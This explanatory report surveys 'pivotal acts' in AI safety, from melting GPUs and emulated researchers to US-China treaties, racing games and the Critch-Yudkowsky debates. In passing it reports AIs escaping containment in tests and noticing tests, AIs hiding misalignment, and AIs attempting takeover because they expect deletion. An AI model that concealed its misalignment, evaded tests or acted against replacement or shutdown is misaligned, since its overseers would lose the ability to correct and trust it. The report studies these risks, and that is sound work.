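# Pivotal acts and joint US-China control of AGI development

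## What is a pivotal act?

In AI safety, a pivotal act is a single step that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, typically by preventing anyone from building an AI that nobody can control. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He described it in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and it spread slowly. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports first hearing the term in 2020, and hearing it far more often after MIRI released a set of recorded conversations about AI risk in 2021. Raemon suspects that most people learned the term from context without reading the definition, which would explain why they now use it for quite different things.

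### AGI, alignment and training compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly, because developers could use an AGI to design its successor.

Engineers train such a system rather than programming it line by line. They write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system can, for instance, hold a conversation, as Yudkowsky explains in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, regardless of speed. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP involves ten trillion trillion operations. Calculation on that scale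 needs large numbers of specialised chips, which governments could count if they wanted to limit AI.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend it to pursue. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, treat misalignment as one of four ways AGI could do severe harm, alongside deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and structural risks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus on how hard alignment will be and quotes the AI company Anthropic, which places the difficulty anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Trial and error may not settle the question, because people who lose control of an AI more powerful than themselves may never get it back and so may not have a second attempt.

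In April 2026, Yudkowsky wrote that AI systems were not yet dangerous enough to cause human extinction, but that their capabilities were growing fast and had exceeded earlier trend lines. Some had escaped containment during tests, and the newest could usually tell when they were being tested. Developers have since released stronger models. None is a superintelligence as defined above, though people in the field disagree about whether the best of them already count as AGI.

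### Why one safe project is not enough

If one developer solves alignment and builds an AGI that does what its operators intend, its competitors still have their own chips, engineers and plans, and any of them can build an AGI without the same precautions. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* gives this as one reason to doubt that successful alignment would remove the risk of extinction, because one friendly AI does not necessarily stop unfriendly ones.

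Making one AGI project safe can leave most of the danger in place. Suppose that ten projects will each build an AGI, and that each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If one of the ten were perfectly safe, the chance would rise only to 0.95^9, or about 63%. These numbers are invented, and real projects are not independent of each other, so this is only an illustration.

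Racing makes these odds worse. Developers race when they build AI faster and less carefully than they would like because they fear a rival will get there first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes racing as prioritizing being first to build AGI over reducing risk. Every racing project is therefore riskier than it needs to be. If racing doubles the risk of each of the ten projects to 10%, the chance that all of them go well drops to about 35%.

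The first well-aligned AGI might protect everybody from later ones, but only if somebody used it to do so. Using it that way would be a pivotal act. In a September 2021 dialogue with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and the more hopeful of the two, Yudkowsky expected that only a very few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years, in the best case. After that, too many people would hold code that would destroy the world once someone turned up its intelligence. Somebody would therefore have to use that initial period to change the situation permanently.

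*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* concludes from the same premises that an aligned AGI in the hands of AI companies would create a lot of value without reducing the risk of extinction, because the companies do not appear to be planning any pivotal act. That seems to assume too much about what companies would do once they had the technology, but the paper is right that making one system safe does not stop the next developer from building an unsafe one.

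### The definition and why it is "guarded"

Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses the term for actions that will make a "large positive difference a billion years later". The timescale is meant to be so long that hardly anything people do today will still matter, unless it affects whether humanity survives and whether its descendants get a good future.

Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one with deliberately narrow limits, because he expected people to stretch it. He gives the example of a funder who worries about extinction and offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher would rather write a paper that is sure to get finished, such as one on truck drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving vehicles. So the researcher argues that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to enter an AI arms race.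 Each link may be true, but the paper would have a tiny effect on the risk of extinction, and the same kind of reasoning would let any research topic count as AI safety.

In one of the Arbital cases that does qualify as a pivotal act, engineers build an AI that can design and make molecular machinery, but they restrict it from modelling human minds in any detail. They instruct it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, and they use the device to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. Each calendar month then gives each researcher more than 800 years of thinking time. The researchers still have to solve alignment, and they might fail, but they are no longer working against the clock at the same speed as everyone else and have practically unlimited time to check their work.

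Yudkowsky does not consider an AI that only proves mathematical theorems pivotal. People would choose the theorems beforehand, a machine would check each proof, and the operators would then discard the proof, so that they learn only that the theorem is provable. It is hard to imagine a safer powerful AI. It could advance mathematics a good deal, and mathematics helps alignment research. But nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world, and other AI projects would carry on as before even after the AI's greatest success. Yudkowsky allows that MIRI would reclassify the device at once if somebody thought of a use for it that changed the situation.

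The two cases differ in how much of the outcome depends on the act. The theorem prover adds to mathematical progress that already comes from many sources. The scanning device produces simulated researchers in a world that would otherwise have none, and this changes the best strategy. Whether an act is pivotal does not depend on how powerful the AI is or how much good it does. A cure for cancer is not a pivotal act on this definition, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

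Yudkowsky also uses a card analogy. Researchers keep dealing from a deck of many ordinary cards and a few aces, which represent superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. Dealing 1% more slowly is not pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is not pivotal either, though it would be highly desirable. Changing the aces in the deck from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. The definition leaves the wide range between these last two cases to judgement, as Yudkowsky more or less concedes. He writes that if people could put solid numbers on the effect of each intervention, they would not need qualitative reasoning about what is pivotal, but he thinks they are unlikely to manage it.

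### The change of meaning in 2021

"Pivotal" originally covered any event that would settle or transform humanity's prospects, for good or ill, so an AI killing everyone counted as a pivotal event. This caused trouble in practice. For example, which pivotal act is easiest depends heavily on whether ruin counts, because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it.

The usage shifted in late 2021, and an editor rewrote the Arbital article to match, with Yudkowsky's agreement. "Pivotal act" now refers only to good events that decisively secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one. Bad events are now called "existential catastrophes", and the article uses "astronomically significant events" to cover both. In texts from before November 2021, "pivotal" may well describe a lethal AI.

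### Does a pivotal act need an AI?

People disagree about whether a US-China treaty that reliably kept everyone from building a superintelligence would be a pivotal act.

Joint US-China control of AGI development would not be a pivotal act under the strict definition, which requires someone to use a powerful AI to carry out the act. AISafety.info, in *What are "pivotal acts"?*, reports that Yudkowsky has stressed this condition but that people often use the term more loosely. In common use, it might include a human attack on a single AI company, which his definition excludes. The entry is not quite consistent, because its summary of typical use also mentions powerful AI, as well as unilateral action. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* also presents regulation as the alternative to a pivotal act.

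Other writers define a pivotal act without mentioning AI. Andrew Critch, a researcher who argues against planning such acts, describes one in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* as a single, large, world-changing act that is enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. This definition doesn't rule out a treaty.

The definition on Arbital does not mention AI either, and its list of potential pivotal acts includes a large enhancement of human intelligence, which might come from biology. The AI condition seems to have two other origins. First, Yudkowsky used the concept to work out the least that an AI would have to do to end the danger, because an AI that does one thing and little else should be safer to build than one that does everything. Second, it seemed to him that the job required superintelligence. He told Ngo in 2021 that if it did not, people could do it right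 away, but that as far as he could tell, "no such human-doable act apparently exists".

That second reason is a factual claim that a successful treaty would refute. MIRI has since moved towards politics. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it expected to prioritise policy and communications over research, and its aims included an international agreement. By April 2026 Yudkowsky was arguing for a worldwide legal ban on further escalation towards superintelligence, with the chips for large AI systems kept in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He did not call the ban a pivotal act when he proposed it. The closest entry on Arbital's lists is a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies, which Arbital lists as a borderline case.

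From here on, this report uses "pivotal act" in the wider sense, so a treaty or a joint project can be one. This choice matters for judging whether any pivotal act is feasible. In the strict sense, a pivotal act requires some developer to reach AGI ahead of the rest, align it well enough to trust it with an enormous task, and finish that task before others catch up. Those are mostly engineering problems, and the deadline might be a few months. Diplomats can start on a treaty before anyone has built or aligned an AGI, but they face problems of inspection, mutual suspicion and enforcement. Whether the engineering is feasible is therefore a separate question from whether the diplomacy is.

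The wider sense makes it easier to call a weak agreement pivotal, so it is worth keeping Yudkowsky's test of effect while dropping the requirement that the act use an AI. This test is hard for political measures to pass. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky points out that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of people, since everyone would still die, only slightly later, and that if a ban exempted one country, a superintelligence could still emerge there.

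Delays are hard to classify. Raemon complains that people apply the term to anything that holds AGI back for a few years or decades. A commenter on the post agrees, but argues that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a way to turn the extra years into a lasting good outcome, or if those who impose it can extend it for as long as they need. For example, six years would be enough if a second plan will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI. By that standard, joint monitoring by Washington and Beijing would qualify if both could sustain it until researchers had solved alignment, but a ten-year halt that expired before then would not.

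## Which pivotal acts have been proposed?

### Disabling AI hardware worldwide

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is melting all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most large AI systems. In his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, the first developer to build AGI would have it design nanosystems, molecular-scale machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and destroy only GPUs. Without GPUs, nobody could train a large rival system, whether or not they had agreed to stop.

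Yudkowsky does not recommend this act. The machines would have to cope with all the complications of the real world, so the developer would have to get a great many details of the AI's alignment right. He has another act in mind, which he did not name, that he thinks would require getting fewer right, but it is just as far outside what politicians would currently consider. The GPU example shows roughly how drastic an act has to be, and he can tell anyone shocked by it that he doesn't plan to do it.

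He did not estimate how long the effect would last. Melting the chips once would leave the factories, designs and engineers, so manufacturers could start replacing the chips immediately unless the nanosystems stayed active and destroyed the new ones too. In that case one developer would be enforcing a permanent ban on a whole class of computers, using an AI that has to keep working as intended for as long as the ban lasts. GPUs also do plenty of work unrelated to AGI, and other processors can run AI too, though less efficiently. Arbital's list of pivotal acts includes a milder, more general entry, in which a limited AI prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. Melting every GPU might well cause unacceptable collateral damage.

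### A limited AI that speeds up alignment research

In the same dialogue, Ngo suggested a different act, in which an AI would make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Although the AI would only produce research, Yudkowsky considers this more dangerous than having it design nanosystems, because an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, whereas one that does engineering can stay ignorant of a lot. He argues that anyone who could safely use an AI to solve alignment could carry out some easier pivotal act first.

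They disagree about whether engineers can build an AI that is brilliant at science but has no drive to change the world. Ngo points out that evolution shaped human brains to compete for power and hardly at all to do science. An AI that matches Einstein at science might therefore be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He also cites GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as some evidence for his view, since it could do reasoning tasks without pursuing goals much.

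Yudkowsky replied that the two abilities have too much in common to separate, just as engineers cannot build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. He granted that an AI with the general intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level, which is roughly what alignment research seems to require. GPT-3 is also weaker evidence for Ngo's view now than it was in 2021, because developers have since trained its successors to carry out long tasks as independent agents.

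Daniel Kokotajlo is more hopeful about using AIs as alignment researchers. He co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments handle AI well. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says that a decade of research by humans alone would probably not solve alignment, but that a billion AI researchers of human ability, thinking 100 times as fast as people, might plausibly solve it in a few years if they were aligned and didn't deceive anyone. People would therefore have to solve part of the problem before they could trust the AIs' help. An AI that understands its situation could hide its misalignment for as long as doing so was useful, and tests might not detect it. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who work on alignment together with AIs to settle on wrong answers.

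Even a correct solution to alignment would not by itself stop other developers from building unsafe AGI. They would have to learn of the solution and accept the extra burden of using it. Kokotajlo compares this burden to seat belts and airbags, which every safe car needs but a developer in a hurry might leave out. So faster alignment research is pivotal only if something else makes every developer adopt the results, or holds the others back until they do.

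### Emulated and enhanced humans

Arbital's fifty emulated researchers avoid some of this trouble because other people already know their characters. At 10,000 times normal speed, each of them would get 2,500 to 20,000 years of thinking in the three months to two years that Yudkowsky expected before AGI spread. They might therefore finish before rivals caught up, even if nobody slowed the rivals. But they would still have to wait for their experiments. A three-week training run on an ordinary computer would seem to them to take more than 500 years.

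Getting the emulations is the hard part. Arbital's version first requires a powerful and partly aligned AI. Neuroscientists might manage without one, but a sufficiently detailed brain scan could let somebody work out how the cortex computes and quickly build an unaligned AI on the same principles, which Arbital counts as an existential catastrophe.

Somebody also has to choose whom to emulate. In the discussion of *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are*, a post on LessWrong, one participant says there are fewer than ten people they would be really confident in uploading, and worries about the uploads' sanity. A lone mind running that much faster than everyone else would be very lonely, though a group of fifty researchers would at least have company. A mind that could copy itself, pause or change its own speed would also face strange questions of identity.

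Enhancing the intelligence of living humans might need no AI, but Arbital counts it as pivotal only if the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. An expensive treatment that adds five IQ points would not qualify, and a gene therapy that brought everybody up to an IQ of 120 would be a borderline case.

The obstacle is how long enhancement takes. In a comment on the announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that if humanity halts AI, it should use the time to enhance people, just as someone drunk or tired should wait before making an important and irreversible decision. One of the scenario's writers answered that raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, would be almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60. The writer considered a small group of exceptionally gifted children more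 realistic, but warned that they might just race to superintelligence faster. The reader expected most enhanced people to want to stop any who did. On either view, enhancement would take decades, so it could leave people better prepared at the end of a long halt, but the halt itself would have to be arranged by other means.

### One project that polices the rest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent any challenge to itself. A company's or state's AGI project could create one by pulling so far ahead that nobody can catch up, then using its lead to stop everyone else. In one version, the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide without asking other countries.

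This would take an AI strong enough to find hidden projects and to overpower or intimidate states with nuclear weapons, and the winner would have to use it before losing its lead. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern challenges advocates of racing on this step. He finds it highly plausible that the United States would reach AGI before China, but only by a year or two at most. Unless the United States then coerces China, a nuclear power, China gets AGI as well and racing has gained the Americans very little. Gwern wants anyone who has such coercion in mind to say so plainly.

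A singleton could last indefinitely, which can't be said with much confidence of any other proposal. But its founders would have built their AI in a race, and nobody could correct them afterwards.

### Defending the world against rogue systems

Another approach is to assume that somebody will eventually build an uncontrolled AI and prepare the world to withstand it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, poses this problem in his post "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?", which appears on the Alignment Forum's *Pivotal Acts* page. Governments and companies might use well-aligned AIs to repair software before attackers could exploit it, detect new pathogens and shut down rogue systems. They would need AIs about as capable as the rogue ones, and probably the authority to act on other people's computers.

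Defence is easier if the first rogue systems are weak, and *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons to expect that some will be. An AI that expects its developers to delete it may attempt a takeover even with little chance of success, because waiting means certain defeat. Other AIs may want something short of global control, or may overestimate themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues that a model that its developers will replace within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance at all. Defenders could then practise on opponents they can beat, and a failed attempt might also change people's minds. In the discussion of *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are*, one candidate for a pivotal event is a takeover that narrowly fails after killing tens of thousands of people or more.

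This works much less well against later systems. A stronger AI that doesn't expect its developers to replace it can behave well while it waits. Some forms of attack are also easier to carry out than to defend against. *AI 2040* considers bioweapons a clear case and favours preventing them over relying on defences, in a passage that the blogger hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*.

Better algorithms could make defence harder. One reader of *AI 2040* expects researchers to discover and publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and cites Byrnes as sharing this view. Defenders would then have to worry about an enormous number of computers. Defence provides extra time only while the defenders' AIs stay ahead, and it does not stop the next developer.

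### Acts that states would carry out together

Critch thinks humanity should make a large change of course, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he objects to relying on one actor to make the whole change. The cooperative proposals divide the work between at least two governments.

In a joint project, the United States, China and perhaps other states would own and run a single AGI programme and ban all others. Neither government would have to fear that the other would build AGI first, but success would depend on one project's alignment work and on finding any project hidden from inspectors.

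Under joint regulation, companies and national projects would remain separate but follow the same rules, and both states would check that they complied. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, mostly because giant data centres are hard to hide, leaving covert projects with the other 1.5%.

A halt agreement would forbid AI development beyond a set level until the parties judged it safe to continue. If they stopped complying before anyone had solved alignment, the race would resume.

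### Plans A, B, C, D and S

The joint regulation in *AI 2040*, called Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* expects AI to dominate the 2028 US presidential election, after which the new president picks a course in 2029. Mowshowitz lists the four alternatives to Plan A that the scenario describes.

Under Plan B, the United States fights China by sabotaging its AI programmes to gain time. The time gained would depend on how much damage the sabotage did and how quickly China could repair it. China would have strong reason to retaliate by sabotaging the data centres that American safety researchers need. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. If he is right, the United States could gain some of that time just by regulating its own companies.

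Plan C is to "burn the lead", meaning that the leading developer uses its lead over rivals to work on safety. This needs no agreement with anyone, but the extra time can't exceed the lead, and Gwern puts the American lead at two years at most. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year even with a lot of help from AI, so Plan C seems to require that alignment be easy or the lead be large. Plan D is to race to superintelligence, which Mowshowitz thinks is mostly what the world is still doing. Racing is a pivotal act only if the winner then stops everyone else.

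Plan S, for "shut it all down", is the most serious competitor to Plan A. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to it, and hardlyworking1 quotes its advice on how to choose. It recommends Plan S to people who think that the agreement would hold and that building more capable AIs early on would do little for safety or add too much risk, and Plan A to people who think that the agreement is unstable and that those AIs would be safe and helpful. *AI 2040* leans towards Plan A. It says that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade into another dangerous race, and that a longer halt gives a covert project more time to succeed.

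Their historical example is START, the series of nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which collapsed after thirty years. The example is slightly odd, since thirty years is three times as long as Plan A is meant to last. Plan A is also an agreement between rivals, so whatever would bring down Plan S could bring down Plan A too. Their stronger argument is that Plan A would produce more alignment research than Plan S before it failed. Soares doubts this. He thinks Plan A would not work as written but might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

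Plan S and Plan A are more similar than their names suggest. The writers' preferred version of Plan S pauses growth in AI capabilities for several years and then lets it resume, while Plan A allows its own pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement describes another option, Plan A*, which would restrict the supply of chips heavily and put less effort into slowing algorithmic progress. The commenter thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The plans also differ in how closely governments would have to watch people. A defender of Plan A in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that surveillance could be worse under most of the alternatives, and concedes that only Plan S has a serious claim to be less worrying.

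### Does stopping rivals buy enough time?

Many of these proposals assume that the people in charge can take as long as they need once no rival can overtake them. Thomas Cederborg disputes this in *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*. He grants that a human enhancement programme has produced smarter people, that a limited AI has then removed all pressure from competing projects, and that the designers only have to decide what a far more powerful successor should aim for, which he calls its alignment target.

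They still might not be able to wait. Their values may drift, and a power struggle may break out over who gets to choose. Anyone who expects to lose that struggle, or who dislikes what the group is turning into, has a reason to launch the successor early. Cederborg calls this internal time pressure.

Haste is risky here because an AI can do exactly what its designers asked and still produce a terrible result. In one of Cederborg's examples, a worldwide electorate must quickly choose among many alignment targets, all but one of them good. The bad target has a flaw that is easy to see once explained, but nobody has noticed it. If that target wins, the AI gives people long and pleasant lives but gently persuades them not to continue the species, and humanity dies out over a few dozen generations without anyone objecting.

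Cederborg and Chi argue in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that enhanced humans and AI assistants may not prevent this kind of mistake. People who are good at making an AI pursue a given target are not necessarily good at judging targets. Developers may also be unable to build a sufficiently helpful assistant without accidentally setting part of the target.

These scenarios are invented, and Cederborg does not show that they are likely, but they do show that stopping every rival doesn't guarantee ample time. An act can be pivotal because it drastically improves the odds, yet still leave the people who carry it out with a deadline.

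Governments that stopped the race by treaty would face domestic pressure from voters who want the benefits of AI and companies that want to resume development. If the treaty broke down, they might also lose some of the time they had gained. Kokotajlo points out that chips keep accumulating during a slowdown, so developers could then race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had otherwise. Plan A would therefore have both sides destroy the data centres they built under the agreement if it ends.

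Nobody knows how much time alignment needs. Kokotajlo is not sure that a decade would be enough, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. An act that gains only a year or two therefore looks inadequate, unless researchers can think much faster than people do now.

| Proposal | Who acts | Capability needed | How it stops dangerous development | Time it buys | What it leaves exposed |
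|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling AI hardware | First developer with AGI | AI that designs self-replicating nanosystems | Destroys the chips that rivals need | Until manufacturers replace the chips, or longer if the nanosystems stay active | Collateral damage; AI on other processors |
| Limited AI for alignment research | A leading developer | Trustworthy AI researchers | Does not stop it; offers others a safe method | No calendar time; might shorten the work to a few years | Hidden misalignment; developers who ignore the results |
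| Emulated researchers | First developer with AGI, or neuroscientists | Brain scanning and very fast emulation | Does not stop it directly; researchers may finish first | 2,500 years of thinking in three months, at 10,000 times normal speed | Sanity and motives of those emulated; AI copied from the brain |
| Enhanced humans | Scientists, parents and governments | Large gains in human intelligence | Does not stop it; may improve later decisions | None; needs decades itself | Everything that happens before the enhanced people grow up |
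| Singleton | One company or state | Decisive lead in AI | Finds and suppresses every rival | Possibly unlimited | Rushed alignment; unchecked power |
| AI-assisted defence | Governments and companies | Aligned AIs about as strong as rogue ones | Does not stop it; contains the results | As long as defenders stay ahead | Attacks that favour the attacker; AI on modest hardware |
| Joint project | The United States, China and perhaps others | Shared control and inspection | Replaces competing projects with one | As long as the partners stay | Failure inside the project; covert projects |
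| Joint regulation (Plan A) | The United States and China first, then others | Inspection of data centres and research | Holds all developers to the same limits | About 10 years in the scenario | Covert projects; collapse with more chips in the world |
| Halt agreement (Plan S) | Governments | Inspection and lasting political support | Forbids work beyond a set level | Perhaps a decade, longer if the agreement holds | Covert projects; a renewed race |
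| Sabotage (Plan B) | The United States | Repeated successful attacks on rival programmes | Damages rival projects | Until rivals recover | Retaliation; misalignment in American projects |
| Burning the lead (Plan C) | The leading developer | A large enough lead | Does not stop rivals; spends the lead on safety | Two years at most, if Gwern's estimate of the lead is right | Rivals who catch up |

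## Should one actor carry out a pivotal act alone?

### The argument for acting alone

The case for letting one AI project impose a solution on everybody else runs roughly like this:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it with great care.
2. Several projects will be able to build AGI soon after the first one does, and sooner or later one of them will build an unsafe one.
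3. Governments will not stop them in time.
4. Therefore the first project to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others, by force if necessary.

Critch attacks a version of this argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had heard it from dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious. He agrees that AGI is that dangerous and that another project would probably build an unsafe one if the world let it. But the version he attacks has no premise about governments, and he thinks the conclusion doesn't follow without one. He argues that a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

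Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the act would have to be drastic because he thinks no "pivotal weak act" exists. This would be something that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do, that people can't already do themselves, and that would still prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. Nobody has named one. Critch agrees that none exists, but takes this as a reason for no single actor to attempt the whole job.

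### The harm a plan does before anyone carries it out

Most of Critch's objections concern the years when an institution intends to carry out a pivotal act but has not yet done so. It has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, so other organisations will not want to work with it. As it grows, its staff will know each other less well, and a new colleague with ordinary opinions may look like someone who could betray the plan. The chief executive also has reason to worry that a developer who would break property law for the greater good might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

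People who change jobs will also take news of the plan to competitors. Those competitors will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will want to build AGI first. If the team builds AGI, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can shut it down or prepare a defence. The team would then be letting an AI that might be deceiving it invade other people's property all over the world.

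*Claim*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models the effect on racing as a game between two equally capable developers. Racing leads to catastrophe with probability p. Both developers value catastrophe at −1 and the status quo at 0. If there is no catastrophe, the first developer to build a friendly AI gets u₁ and the other gets a smaller amount, u₂. The winner immediately controls all other AI development, so the probability of catastrophe is p whether one developer races or both do.

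If its rival is racing, a developer can expect −p + (1−p)u₂ by staying out. If it races too, with an even chance of winning, it can expect −p + (1−p)(u₁+u₂)/2, which is always better. If, to use invented numbers, p is 10%, u₁ is 0.5 and u₂ is −0.5, a developer that races alone expects 0.35 and its rival expects −0.55. So both race and each expects −0.1, although each would have had 0 if neither had raced. The post's author used software for the algebra and did not check the results carefully, but this simple case is easy to verify by hand. A threat to destroy the loser's hardware makes coming second worse, which lowers u₂.

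John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting the major governments to act together. Wentworth thinks that aiming to act alone makes success multiple orders of magnitude more likely, even after rivals react. As a comparison, he noted that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, even though the risk is easy to understand and there is no giant economic incentive to continue. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act as if nothing had led up to it.

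Wentworth is right that the two routes need comparing, but he gave no calculation for his orders of magnitude. Another commenter raised a problem that makes them hard to believe. Once a company had melted the world's GPUs, every government would consider it an enemy. Unless it could defend itself, they would destroy it and rebuild the chip factories. So it would need an AI that could defeat every army, or persuade or replace governments. Aligning such an AI seems hardly easier than solving alignment completely, which a limited act was supposed to make unnecessary. Wentworth suggested propaganda, or GPU-destroying nanomachines that are extremely hard to eradicate, but the commenter expected people to find ways around the nanomachines' definition of a GPU.

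### A process with many participants

Critch wants humanity to be able to disable dangerous hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has leaked onto the internet, but he objects to AGI developers planning and building the means to do it. In his second essay, two months later, he uses the term "pivotal outcome" for the result humanity needs, and says many institutions could reach it together through a "pivotal process".

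Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become far more secure, and a network of emitters would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them and various states installed them in their own territory. Critch thinks the process would be safer because it can happen piece by piece, and easier because nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains. He doesn't claim that humanity will manage the coordination.

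Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence countries would face if they refused. He thought Critch's proposal sounded milder than melting GPUs only because it was vaguer. He called the idea of humanity building emergency shutdown tools "obviously impossible in real life" and told Critch to try getting gain-of-function research banned first, which he thought should be vastly simpler. His questions about the immune system are fair, but a company that imposed the same system alone would have to answer them too.

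Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that Critch's process might be safer only in a narrow sense. When American regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Likewise, extra steps and participants could slow the most careful AGI project until a careless one overtook it.

Readers of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed mostly about politics. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour acting alone are just more pessimistic about persuading global institutions. Another wrote that any realistic plan needs both technical and political ability, and that the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. At the extremes, somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support,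 and a ruler who already controlled the world would need no technology.

### Does it have to be one decisive act?

Some critics think the concept of a pivotal act makes people overlook useful work. One commenter on Critch's second essay complained that it rules out a process with an 80% chance of getting another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously, though small shifts like this might add up. In the discussion of Raemon's post, a critic compared AI to a nuclear power plant. A SWAT team could have prevented Chernobyl by storming the control room and safely stopping the reactor, but nuclear plants are safe mostly because many layers of protection stop failures from spreading.

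A defender of the concept replied that AGI is too new for us to learn much about it from general rules about complex systems. Raemon added that many plans sound helpful but never add up to ending the danger. Bensinger compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock. If the future is saved, he thought there was a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process would be the reason, while the commenter he was arguing with gave pivotal acts roughly the same odds. Bensinger thought that people who think a pivotal act is unlikely to be necessary should still discuss it openly, in case it turns out to be.

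In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts much of Yudkowsky's case, including that AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity and that the world may respond unproductively even if everyone recognises the risk. But he doubts that a single act is the answer. He wants aligned AIs to run factories, write software, manage militaries, advance alignment research and help enforce agreements between AI companies. If they did these things about as well as unaligned AIs, which he calls competitive alignment, people could compete with a smaller coalition that used unaligned ones.

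Christiano also measures time by how much thinking and acting gets done. Once AI has transformed the economy, five calendar years might bring as much change as thousands of years at today's pace. Technologies that can destroy the world will still appear, but he expects people to respond with better defences, then with treaties on particular technologies, and eventually perhaps with a strong world government. He thinks such a government is more likely to come from gradual political change or conflict among states than from an AI company taking over the world.

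Bensinger replied that equally capable aligned AIs don't solve the problem if attack is easier than defence. He said that even if people could align the strongest systems five years after the invention of AGI, they would need to carry out a pivotal act immediately or die. Other participants pointed to a different disagreement. Yudkowsky thinks that a single AI could rapidly gain enormous power over the rest of the world, which would leave no time for Christiano's gradual adjustment. Christiano's view depends on competitive alignment working, and he says that without AIs that represent human interests reasonably well, everyone is probably dead anyway.

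Soares thinks making an AI harmless is an achievement only if the AI can also do something pivotal, since developers can already build AIs that won't destroy the world. In October 2022 he defined a "safe" AGI as one with no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He defended this low standard by arguing that anyone who met it with an AI powerful enough to end the danger would have solved most of the alignment problem and could easily reduce the risk much further.

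### If the companies have no such plan

Critch noted with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to favour pivotal acts. Some advocates of regulation want laws, rather than a pivotal act, to stop people from building dangerous AI. They argue that if regulation can deny such AI to almost everyone, it could also deny it to the leading companies, which amounts to a pause. If governments can keep everyone from building it for as long as necessary, they have removed the danger without solving alignment. On this view, people who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation first and could leave alignment to industry.

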